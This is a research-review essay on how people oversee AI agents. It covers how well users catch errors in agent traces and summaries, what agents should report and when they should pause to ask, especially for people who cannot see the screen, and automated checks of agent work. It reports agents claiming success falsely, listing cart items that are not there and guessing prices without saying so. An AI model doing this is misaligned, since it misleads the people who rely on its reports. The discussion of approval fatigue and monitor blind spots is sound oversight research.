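| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a cart | 1 of 9 | The cart lacked an item that the log listed |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent didn't scroll down to the appetiser section |
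| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent estimated a youth price it couldn't find |

In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had added three items. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser contained two.

The agent estimated the youth price in six of the aquarium attempts. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants realised this, one because Magentic-UI asked and the other because they happened to be watching.

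Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Several looked mainly at the final answer, or read further only if something in it seemed unlikely. Checking this way misses a wrong price that looks plausible. Others had doubts but did not pursue them. One saw that the agent was "not on the official website" and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

Most of a trace is of little use for checking the answer. In *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), two researchers went through 96 runs by web agents and marked the steps a person would need to see to verify the result. The average run had about twelve steps, and only three were needed. A summary that kept the right steps could therefore save a reader a lot of work.

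### Why a sensible process misled people

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three kinds of summary, which they wrote by hand for finished runs. The first was a flowchart of the agent's steps. The second was a short text with citations that opened the relevant screenshots. The third listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each requirement met. Participants could also open the full trace, and had to say whether the agent's answer was correct or that they had too little information to tell.

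| Summary | Right judgement when the answer was wrong | Right judgement when the answer was correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The ranking is tentative. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, so the best and worst summaries differ by six judgements. Each summary also had its own set of tasks, and the flowchart's may have been harder. People took longest with the list, which may explain some of its advantage.

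When people accepted a wrong answer, the reason they gave most often was that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable," and added that they might have done the same.

That tests the agent's plan, and a good plan can still be carried out badly. Suppose a booking agent searches the right site, filters by price, compares the results and then reads the price from the wrong row. Its flowchart would look the same if it had read the right row. Wrong answers come from a sensible process almost as often as right ones do, so seeing such a process should barely change how much the reader trusts the answer. The flowchart seemed to reassure people because they could follow every step and found nothing to object to.

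Reading about the process did help when the agent's method was wrong. One participant spotted that the agent had never checked whether the author of a review had a child, although the task required it. Readers can notice a missing step in an honest account, but they can't tell from the account that a step was done badly if the agent describes it as successful.

Supporting evidence could also falsely reassure people. One participant accepted a wrong answer because "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Others did not open some screenshots, or thought they had checked everything when they hadn't.

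The list of requirements may have worked better because it directed people to the result. It could also show what the agent had failed to find. One participant said that the other two summaries had conveyed "confidence in the result when there really wasn't any". But the researchers relied on the trace to tick requirements, so they also ticked any that the agent had wrongly written it had met. A real product would have the same weakness if it built the list from the agent's account.

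### Faster and more confident

For the third study, the researchers built an interface that combined the list with the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot, and a symbol showed whether the agent had met the requirement, contradicted it or left it unresolved. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. They used the ordinary trace for four answers and the new interface for the other four. They had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

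The researchers give the differences as Hedges' $g$, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual values. A correction makes it slightly smaller in small samples. For two separate groups of measurements,

$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2)-9}\right)\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old}}}{s}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of measurements and $s$ is their pooled standard deviation. For example, participants rated their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 7. When they missed an error, the average was 3.64 with the ordinary trace and 4.82 with the new interface. There were 11 such cases with each, and the pooled standard deviation was about 1.34:

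$$g \approx 0.96 \times \frac{4.82 - 3.64}{1.34} \approx 0.85$$

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Effect size measures how big a difference is relative to the usual variation, but not how certain it is, so the intervals matter too.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | $g$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
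| Time taken when the person caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when the person missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

All three intervals are wide. Only the one for confidence excludes zero, and it barely does. Across all answers, the new interface saved just 12 seconds on average ($g$ = −0.29).

The small gain in accuracy came from participants wrongly rejecting fewer correct answers: two with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. They caught the same number of wrong answers with each, 13 of 24. The published averages are consistent with only this set of counts.

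Reading the account still helped people find errors. With the new interface, they accepted all 24 correct answers and 11 of the 24 wrong ones. The Qwen agent that Kumar and colleagues ran on OSWorld failed about 20% of its tasks, and the failure rate was about the same among tasks it claimed to have completed. If readers accepted its work at the same rates as in the interface study, about 10% of the tasks they approved would be failures. But the readers in that study had a detailed trace, screenshots and the web, and they had been asked to look for mistakes.

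Some participants redid the task themselves on the web. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may have made the results of the two interfaces more similar. If so, the errors participants caught are weaker evidence about the trace than they seem. The researchers also suspect that the rows of green ticks made participants more confident.

Zhang and colleagues found much the same pattern in a study with a different design. They tested HANSEL, which uses a language model to pick out the pages behind an agent's answer, then reopens them as live pages with the agent's filters in place and the key passages highlighted. Fourteen participants each checked eight answers, half of them wrong, and had to submit the correct answer. They used HANSEL for four answers and the agent's response with source links for the other four. Both versions included the agent's step-by-step record.

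When participants got the answer right, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without. They were right 82.1% of the time with it and 75.0% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the agent was wrong, they corrected it in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without. Their average confidence was 6.05 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.82 without.

HANSEL also changed how people checked. Without it, they often repeated the agent's search in their own browser, and some started there without relying on the agent's answer. With it, nobody who reached the right answer started that way, and half of the successful checks took place entirely within the interface. Staying in the interface saves time, but the reader then sees mostly what the system has selected. According to Zhang and colleagues, some participants mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected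 actions, without examining whether they were correct.

### Checking without finding the fault

People can check a lot and still miss the error. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) distinguishes three meanings of "oversight". Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do, such as reading the code, running a test or asking the agent a question. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the fault.

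Thirty-six participants each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a "silent" defect that the tests didn't reveal. The researchers had told the participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix it, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had gone beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, so a lack of activity was not the main problem.

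| How far the check got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Only the required tests | 6 |
| A general check, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| A specific check, but for the wrong problem | 5 |
| Evidence of the defect, which the participant didn't recognise | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced evidence of the defect. One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check the code" might not expose this error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero, but the participant had to think of refunds to try that test.

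Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Participants spent almost twice as long on tasks where they found the defect as on tasks where they missed it (10.8 minutes against 5.8), but they were about equally confident in both cases.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with failing tests, but in 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. This is weak evidence at most, because the second group had only six people and the success rate was about 40% whether the silent defect came before or after the visible failure. If the effect is real, a person whose agent usually succeeds would be less careful most of the time.

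The defects were artificial, and participants fixed between 8% and 75% of them depending on the task, so the overall rate is a poor guide to other kinds of work. The ways the checks fell short seem more likely to recur in other work. When a traveller uses a booking agent, asking "Are you sure?" is a general check, while asking for the total including city tax is a specific one.

### Watching the agent at work

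People might find errors more easily by supervising an agent during the work than by reading its account afterwards. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of supervision on websites with dark patterns, designs that steer people into choices against their interests, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. Twenty-two participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on eight others. When supervising, they watched recordings that showed the agent's written plan in one panel and its actions on the screen in another, and they could stop the agent if they disagreed.

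People supervising an agent avoided ten of the 16 dark patterns more often than people working alone, four equally often and two less often. For settings selected in advance, the avoidance rate was 80% among supervisors and 33% among people working alone. Each rate is based on only about eleven people.

But participants reported seeing nothing manipulative more often when they supervised the agent (66% of tasks) than when they worked alone (59%). While supervising, they often avoided a trap without recognising it, because they stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected.

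Participants looked at the product the agent had picked and ignored the rest of the page, which Tang and colleagues call "attentional tunneling". One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Eight said they switched between the text and the screen and often missed actions because the display changed so fast. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, and some stopped watching the screen and followed only the plan.

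Without supervision, Operator had avoided eleven of the dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervised runs avoided those five 25% to 82% of the time, and each of the others more than 90% of the time. It seems that when the agent handed over the decision, people often approved things that they hadn't understood or that they thought were normal. Many, for instance, thought it was normal to have to create an account.

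The timing of supervision mattered in a larger experiment. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how the work was divided and how closely the person was involved. The strategy had a more consistent effect on how often people encountered a problematic action than on whether they corrected one they could see. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people were not correspondingly better at stepping in when one occurred. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they recognized that they needed to make a decision.

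The part of supervision that involves watching helped least. This is mildly encouraging for people who can't see the screen, because an agent can read out a plan before it starts.

### What follows for people who can't see the screen

The participants in these studies had far more information than a person who hears only a closing message. Most could open screenshots, yet they still missed many errors. A listener also can't count on hearing more when the agent has done something unplanned. In the coding sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found no relationship between how far the agent had departed from its plan and how much of the log a language model could reconstruct from the report.

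People who can't see the screen can detect some errors from the agent's account, but not others. If the agent says it estimated the youth price, a listener can object as well as anyone else. If it says there are three items in the cart when there are two, the listener needs another way to check the cart. A blind person at the computer could do this with a screen reader, but someone giving orders from a car could not.

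Someone who can only listen to the agent's account would also notice less. The supervisors who looked only at the product that Operator had picked could have looked at the others, but a listener wouldn't know about products the agent didn't mention. Blind people in the Morae study had this problem when the agent chose among equally cheap options.

The evidence that people who can't see the screen find fewer errors is indirect. More information can make real readers do worse, although it wouldn't for a perfectly rational reader. In the third Magentic-UI study, additional guidance made people more confident without helping them catch more wrong answers. Someone who knows they can't check may also be warier, ask better questions or keep important tasks for themselves, and they don't have to divide their attention between two panels.

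Screenshots may have helped less than one would think. The person with the missing cart item had the browser view next to the log and believed the log. In the programming study, nearly everything the participants needed was text. Most of those who failed hadn't thought of the right test, and seeing the screen would not have helped them think of it. If sighted people rely mainly on the text anyway, they might do almost as well without screenshots.

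How much harder it is to catch errors without seeing the screen depends on how people in the studies caught them. People who found errors in the text would presumably still find them, but those who used a screenshot or redid the task in a browser would not, unless the website was accessible and they had time to go through it. None of the studies separates these cases, and none reports including blind participants.

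The study settings also differ from ordinary use. Half of the answers in the third Magentic-UI study and in HANSEL were wrong, and the participants knew their job was to judge the answers. People who are used to hearing "Done" after successful runs would probably look less closely. The studies also used older agents, which probably made more of the obvious mistakes that a reader can catch.

A direct test would have everyone check the same finished runs. Some sighted participants would get the agent's text and the screenshots, others would get only the text, and blind participants would get the text through a screen reader. Comparing the two sighted groups would show how much the screenshots help, and comparing the two text-only groups would show whether experience of working without a screen partly makes up for not having them. The groups would have to be larger than in past studies. To distinguish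 reliably between catching 54% of wrong answers, as in the third Magentic-UI study, and catching 35%, researchers would need roughly 100 judgements of wrong answers per group, about four times as many as that study had for each interface.

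## What should an agent report, and when should it stop and ask?

An agent should report any fact that could affect whether the user accepts the result, changes it, undoes it or finds out more. For example, a traveller needs to hear that the agent bought insurance, but not that it closed a pop-up.

### What the person needs to know

The most useful things to report are usually the end state and how the agent checked it. An agent that says "booked" may be relying on its own click, a confirmation page or the hotel's records. Shi and DiFranzo argue that public descriptions of a check should state who or what does it, what evidence the checker gets, how that evidence differs from what the agent relied on, and what happens if the check fails. A spoken report can cover the essentials briefly: "The site's confirmation page shows Friday, but I haven't checked with the hotel."

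The person also needs to know which choices the agent made for them and what the alternatives were. In the dark-pattern study by Tang and colleagues, participants were frustrated when Operator picked one of several valid options without consulting them.

Assumptions are choices too, though the agent may not present them that way. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes AgentMonBench, which tests whether monitoring systems can find consequential choices that an agent never told the user about. These include assumptions the agent made because the request was incomplete, and departures from what the user asked for. In the hotel case, "I assumed one adult" would report an assumption, and "it's 8 euros over your limit" would report a departure.

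Before a payment or an irreversible step, the agent should report the exact figures and terms. Shi and DiFranzo note that a booking log can record a purchase even if the traveller never saw the final fare or the cancellation terms.

An agent should also say what it didn't do or couldn't find. The agents that reviewed files for Smyth and colleagues missed many defects, but a user who knew the review was incomplete could look again. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, includes expressing uncertainty and controlling side effects among the ways to reduce harm from mistakes in carrying out a task.

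Some side effects outlast the task, such as a new account or a saved card. One of the people Peng and Li interviewed said the most useful thing would be "a summary of what is still there now". Users also need to know which effects they can undo, and how. An agent can easily take an item out of a cart, but after a mistaken non-refundable booking the traveller may have to seek compensation. Shi and DiFranzo found a clear description of recovery in only 2 of their 63 public sources.

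An agent can't report something it never noticed, but a fixed list of what to report may help it notice more. For example, if it has to state the total, it must look at the receipt, where it might notice the insurance.

### What AgentTrace adds

Peng and Li designed a prototype, AgentTrace, to help people reconstruct a finished run. After collecting documentation, security reports, news stories and tutorials about the agent OpenClaw, they interviewed 16 people aged 20 to 38, some with little technical background and some who deployed agents themselves. They showed each person rough designs for an account of a run and asked which parts would help. One said, "I do not just want the system to warn me before it acts", and also wanted to know exactly what it had done and whether to undo anything. Another had assumed that an agent would "kind of stop and ask me a lot", and realised only during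 the interview that it might keep going.

AgentTrace divides the record of a run into five dimensions. The hotel examples here are invented:

| Dimension | What it shows | Hotel example |
|---|---|---|
| Task timeline | The steps in order, grouped into readable events | Searched, chose a room, added insurance, paid |
| Resource touchpoints | The files, sites, accounts and credentials the agent used | The booking site, your email address, your card |
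| Permission history | The tool, account and approval behind each step | You approved a room under 150 euros, but no insurance |
| Action provenance | What prompted each step | A message on the payment page recommended insurance |
| Persistent side effects | What remains after the task | A reservation, an insurance policy, a new account |

Twelve other people then tested the prototype on three scripted runs. In one, an agent got a Python project working but also changed settings that affected the rest of the computer. Each participant inspected every run twice, once with AgentTrace and once with a chat-style summary and a simplified log.

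| Measure | Summary and log | AgentTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 61.3% | 84.7% |
| Risky actions identified (0–5) | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Quality of the clean-up plan (0–4) | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Confidence in judging safety (1–7) | 3.1 | 5.4 |

With the summary, participants often understood that the task had succeeded but struggled to work out what else had changed. Their cleanup plans were vague, such as uninstalling the agent. With AgentTrace, they more often named specific settings, packages or background tasks to inspect.

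These results are more encouraging than those from the Magentic-UI summaries, where people became more confident but caught no more errors. However, many of the questions were about information that AgentTrace displays separately, such as changes that remained after the task. The study therefore shows that people can use this information when they get it, but not that five separate views are the best way to provide it. The runs were also scripted, so the study didn't test the prototype with an incomplete log.

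Participants most often named the timeline, the list of persistent changes and the permission history as useful, while some found the provenance view hard to follow. A listener can't glance between views, so a spoken report could start with the result and any changes that remain, and give the reasons for each step only if the person asks.

### Two reports on the same booking

Suppose the traveller asks for a room near the conference centre on Friday for under 150 euros. The agent finds one for 140 euros, ticks a box for 18 euros of insurance and pays 158 euros. A typical report might be:

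> Done! I've booked you a double room at the Hotel Astoria, a short walk from the conference centre, for Friday night at 140 euros. A confirmation email is on its way. Have a great trip!

Every claim in this report may be true, since the room did cost 140 euros. A report that covers the whole list might be:

> The booking site has confirmed a room at the Hotel Astoria for Friday the 12th. I haven't checked with the hotel. You paid 158 euros, 8 over your limit, because I added 18 euros of insurance you didn't ask for. You can cancel the insurance until the 19th, but not the room. The Park cost the same and was refundable, but it's a longer walk. I assumed one adult. I couldn't find out when check-in closes. The site now has an account in your name with your card saved. Should I cancel the insurance and delete the card?

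At 150 words a minute, the typical report takes 14 seconds to hear and the full one takes 39. Someone who hears twenty reports a day would spend about eight more minutes listening with the full reports. If only one of the twenty contained something they would act on, eight minutes would be a reasonable time to spend learning about an unwanted payment, but a long time to spend learning about a saved email address.

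The listener's memory may limit the report more than time does. The full report contains about a dozen facts, and the blind shoppers who used Operator by voice could keep track of only about three products at once. Someone listening in a taxi might remember the walk to the Park but forget the insurance.

A better spoken report would start with whatever the traveller needs to decide: "The site has confirmed your room, but I added 18 euros of insurance you didn't ask for, which took you over budget. Should I cancel it?" That takes about ten seconds, less than the typical report, and the traveller could ask for the rest. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving different audiences different views of one record, all tied to the same action, so that later explanations can't depart from what happened. A short report and its longer version could likewise both draw on one record.

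### When to tell the person

The traveller might have preferred the refundable room at the Park, but even the full report reaches them only after the agent has paid for a room they can't cancel. The agent could have raised the choice when it described its plan, while it was working, or just before it paid.

Research on human operators of military and industrial automation gives some guidance on what to tell people at each point. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army, divided the information an operator needs into three levels:

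1. What the agent is doing, and what it intends to do.
2. Why, including the constraints it is considering.
3. What it expects to happen, how likely that is, and how uncertain it is.

An operator with little time may need only the proposed action and the expected result. For the hotel, the agent would say, "I'm about to pay 158 euros for a room you can't cancel." Leaving out the reasons also helps here, because people in the Magentic-UI studies often accepted wrong answers after reading about a sensible process.

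The same report warns that more information means more work for the operator, and suggests that well-designed graphics can offset some of that work. A listener can't benefit from graphics, so an agent that speaks has more reason to be selective about what it reports.

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments on this kind of information. It generally helped people who had to respond to an agent's proposals or intervene in its work. In three experiments, for example, people judged proposals more accurately when they knew more about them. The results were mixed for people who only monitored an agent. Workload rose in just two experiments, in one of them apparently because there was more text to read.

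Most of the experiments used visual displays, and more than half had a military setting. But one tested spoken feedback with nuclear control-room operators. They reported a better grasp of the situation when the feedback covered what had failed and why than when it covered only what had failed or when there was no spoken feedback. In another experiment, a robot told its supervisor what it saw and how it was turning, and adding the purpose of the turn made no difference. Explanations may be worth hearing when something goes wrong but add little when the work is routine.

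**The plan.** A person can correct a plan before the agent has spent any money, and people seem to engage with plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents and only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. Some of the rejected plans may be part of working out what the user wants. A plan is also incomplete, since the agent may not discover the insurance box until it reaches the payment page. Approving the plan shouldn't count as approving everything the agent finds along the way.

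Running commentary is the easiest kind of report to ignore. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped an agent's reasoning or gave up on it because there was too much. One said that following it closely made them "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it. A person who can't see the screen still needs to know whether the agent is working or waiting for an answer, but a sound can convey that.

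Shi and DiFranzo say an agent should ask for confirmation before steps that are consequential and hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, or when other people are affected. Before booking travel, it should give the exact itinerary, the final price, the travellers affected and any restrictions, because "Shall I proceed?" may leave out too much. Only 6 of the 63 sources in their audit clearly described where such checkpoints go.

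The type of action is a poor guide to when an agent should ask for confirmation. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a single click can be high-risk if it confirms something destructive. Clicking "Continue" may open the next page of a form or charge a card. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that, for approvals in general, the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. If the agent ticked the insurance box three pages earlier, a request to approve the click on "Pay" won't reveal it, so the agent should instead ask the person to approve "158 euros, including 18 for insurance".

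The agent's final report can describe what happened, including anything that differed from the plan. It can be short if the agent asked about the important choices along the way.

### How Morae decides when to pause

Morae, the 2025 browser agent that Peng and colleagues built after their field study, is the most fully described attempt to put this into practice for blind users. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its main feature is a rule for deciding, before each step, whether to carry on or ask the user.

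Morae first identifies any "critical" actions, meaning those that involve the user's preferences or reveal information needed to judge whether there is a choice. Then it writes questions for itself, such as whether several products match the request or whether the request leaves out something the form requires. It answers each one "yes", "no", "unanswerable" or "not important", and carries on after either of the last two. Let $A = 1$ if any answer is "yes", and let $I = 1$ if Morae has recorded enough detail for the user to make an informed choice. Otherwise each is 0. Its decision is then:

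$$D = \begin{cases} \text{carry out the critical actions} & \text{if any remain} \\ \text{pause and ask the user} & \text{if } A = 1 \text{ and } I = 1 \\ \text{gather more details} & \text{if } A = 1 \text{ and } I = 0 \\ \text{continue with the plan} & \text{if } A = 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose a user asks for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water. Sorting by price is critical because it shows whether there is a tie. If three flavours cost the same, $A$ becomes 1. Morae then reads any flavours and ratings it hasn't yet collected before it pauses to ask which one the user wants, because the question would be useless without those details.

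When Morae pauses, it creates a small form with labelled headings that a screen reader can navigate. It uses radio buttons for a single choice and text fields for details such as a meeting time. For a flight request with no date or cabin class, it lists the missing details and the defaults the site has filled in. The user can answer through the form or by typing.

Morae also plays sounds as it works:

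| Event | Sound |
|---|---|
| It selects a button or link | A click |
| It enters text | Typing |
| It needs an answer | A distinctive prompting tone |
| An action succeeds | A confirmation sound |

The user can tell from these sounds what kind of step Morae has taken, but not which button it clicked. The prompting tone matters most, because a user who doesn't know the agent is waiting will lose time, as some screen-reader users of Copilot did.

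After a task, the user can ask a different model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, to check the result visually. Gemini may correctly read something that GPT-4o misread, but it could also make the same mistake. Since the check is optional, it won't help a user who has no reason to be suspicious.

### How well the pauses worked

Peng and colleagues tested the pausing rule on 256 tasks from the field study, half of which required a pause. To succeed on those, an agent had to pause at exactly the step the researchers had marked. On the rest, it had to finish without pausing. They ran each task three times with Morae, OpenAI's Operator and three simpler versions of Morae.

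| Method | Success when a pause was needed | Success when no pause was needed | Precision | Recall | F1 for pausing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to pause when unsure | 18.0% | 33.1% | 60.0% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Questions at the first step only | 32.3% | 25.0% | 30.2% | 40.8% | 34.8% |
| Questions at every step | 41.1% | 27.9% | 32.6% | 57.9% | 41.7% |
| Operator | 50.8% | 55.5% | 58.7% | 59.1% | 59.0% |
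| Morae | 65.6% | 44.8% | 59.7% | 69.8% | 64.4% |

Telling the agent to pause whenever the user's preferences were unclear had little effect, even with three examples. Morae found more of the points where it should ask but still missed about three in ten, and about four in ten of its pauses were unnecessary or too early.

Morae's overall success rate was slightly higher than Operator's, 55.2% against 53.1%, but which agent does better depends on how many tasks need a pause. Given the success rates above, Morae comes out ahead only if more than about 42% of tasks need one. In the field study, 38% of the tasks that the agent marked as completed (182 of 484) involved an unclear request or several valid options. At that rate, Operator would be about one percentage point ahead. Success rates also give the same weight to a needless question and an unwanted purchase, though few users would consider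 them equally bad.

Morae failed many of the tasks that needed no pause, but pausing may not be the reason. The simpler versions of Morae ran on the same model and did worse on those tasks. Operator did better than Morae, but it used a model that OpenAI had trained specifically to operate screens, which could explain much of its lead.

In the user study, ten blind or low-vision people used Morae, Operator and the newest version of TaxyAI to do nine tasks on Target, Google Calendar and Google Docs.

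| Average per participant | TaxyAI | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Choices that matched their preferences | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Time | 56 seconds | 87 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Usefulness rating (1–7) | 3.2 | 5.6 | 6.5 |

Participants' choices also varied more with Morae. Peng and colleagues measure this with entropy, which is zero when everyone ends up with the same option. Entropy was 1.58 for Morae, 0.86 for Operator and 0.22 for TaxyAI. If the unit is bits, an even split among three options would give 1.58, and a split of about 96% to 4% between two options would give 0.22. An agent that always picks the first result would produce a similarly low figure, whatever its users wanted.

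All ten participants preferred Morae, but it differed from Operator in more than its pauses. Operator worked in a remote browser and sent back pictures of the screen, which participants couldn't inspect with their screen readers. Morae worked in the participant's own browser and played sounds at each step. The study therefore can't separate the benefit of being asked from the benefit of being able to check the agent's work.

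Participants also disagreed about how often they wanted to be asked. One was comfortable letting the agent proceed but thought other blind users might want more pauses, and suggested a setting to control them. Another wanted the agent to report how confident it was in its suggestions. Peng and colleagues propose scoring each step by how much it needs a pause, and pausing when the score passes a threshold that adapts to the user. A payment would trigger a pause more readily than scrolling.

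Both agents are now old. Current models would probably finish more of the tasks, but they may not be any better at stopping to ask when they should.

### The cost of asking too often

Evidence from coding agents suggests that people often don't think about their answers to an agent's questions, which weakens the case for asking frequently. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use its coding agent, and replaced one permission request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

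Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check. The testers also had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Fatigue can't fully explain the approvals, since more than four in five testers approved the command even early on.

Poorly worded requests may be another reason. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports of problems with agents and files. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, sometimes because the user had switched off approval requests to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the request was uninformative, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval requests in real products show only a raw command on one line.

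Someone who can't see the screen is worse off, because the agent's wording may be all they have to go on. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that putting a person in the loop is a real solution only if that person can see into the loop independently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also cites Google DeepMind's warning about attacks designed to wear users down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

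One alternative is to let people set rules before they walk away, so that the agent needs to ask less often. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found that such rules blocked less overreach, meaning actions beyond what the agent should have done, than asking people about each action. People who were asked approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions, and the rules people wrote themselves blocked about 25 percentage points fewer in the initial sample. Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, so the true difference could be from 10 to 40 points.

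Another approach is to ask only about risky actions. In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security* found this approach only in research. Anthropic's automated check, the default for many users of its coding agent since August, is similar. It allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the check to most Claude apps.

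Such a filter can reduce requests for permission, for example by stopping an agent from sending card details to a stranger, but it can't settle questions of preference, such as whether the traveller would walk ten more minutes for a refundable room. These questions may also be harder to answer by reflex, because "yes" isn't an answer to "The Astoria or the Park?" The evidence on fatigue mostly concerns requests for permission, and the Morae sessions lasted only two hours, so nobody knows how people would respond to questions of preference after a month. They might well start picking the first option, given that four in ten of the pauses were misplaced.

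OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* expects an agent to fill in missing details on its own while carefully controlling its effects on the world. The Model Spec itself tells the agent to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask when appropriate. A simple calculation can help to reconcile the two. Let $q$ be the chance that the person would have chosen differently, $L$ the loss that would remain after undoing the choice, and $c$ the cost of interrupting them. The agent should ask when

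$$q \times L > c$$

If the 18-euro insurance can't be cancelled and there is a 70% chance that the traveller doesn't want it, the expected loss is 12.60 euros, and most people would accept a short interruption to avoid that. If the traveller can cancel it for free, the loss is close to zero, and the agent can wait and mention the insurance in its final report. The cost $c$ should include the chance that each unnecessary question makes the person less careful in answering the next one.

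The person may also be unreachable. The agent could then do everything up to the payment, or book the refundable room so that the traveller can still change it. By the time the person answers, the price or availability may have changed. The agent should therefore treat "yes" as approval of a particular room at a particular total, check both before paying, and ask again if either is different.

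## What can check the report when the person cannot?

An agent can check a hotel's price before it pays, but the traveller still learns the result only from the agent. Software that the agent doesn't control could check the work too. Researchers have developed four kinds of check, shown here for the hotel booking:

| Check | What it reads | What it might catch | What it might miss |
|---|---|---|---|
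| End-state test | The files, pages and accounts the agent leaves behind | No reservation exists | Unwanted insurance, if the test doesn't mention it |
| Links from claims to evidence | The action log and its outputs | The agent claims to have compared six hotels but opened two | The agent opened all six but misread a price |
| A model that compares report and records | The report, the log and sometimes screenshots | The report promises free cancellation and the page says otherwise | The agent doesn't mention the insurance |
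| Behaviour alarm | The pace and pattern of the run | The agent keeps returning to the same form | A quick, smooth booking for the wrong Friday |

### A test of the end state

The most direct check is to test the computer's end state without relying on the report, as the scripts in OSWorld do. According to *AgentHorizon* (2026), benchmarks of this kind need a separate script for each task.

Fixing the test in advance keeps anyone from adjusting the standard to suit what the agent delivered, and hiding it stops the agent from working towards the test instead of the task. Even an accidental hint can invalidate the result. The developer who ran the 160 browser tests also tried disrupting the login page, and in one round the software leaked a description of the disruption into the agent's prompt. The agent then made no false success claims under three kinds of disruption, and for a few hours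 the developer thought the disruptions had prevented the false claims.

Benchmark designers can write such tests because they choose the task, set up the computer, know the right answer and can read everything on the machine. When Sun and colleagues tested their checking system, VeriCUA, on an emulated Android phone, it had full administrator access and a record of the apps' storage from before the run. In one run, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media storage, but a judge that saw only the final screenshot passed the run.

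An everyday request has none of these advantages. "Near the conference centre" has no exact meaning, the reservation is in a database that the traveller's software can't read, and writing a good test could take longer than booking the room. The test also covers only what its author thought of. A script that checks for a Friday reservation under 150 euros would pass a booking even if the agent had also created an unwanted account and saved the traveller's card.

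A model could write the test instead. Sun and colleagues tried this for comparison, giving a model full access to the machine and asking it for one script per task. The scripts wrongly passed between 17% and 26% of the runs that had failed. Some looked for the result in the wrong place because the model had written them without first exploring the software.

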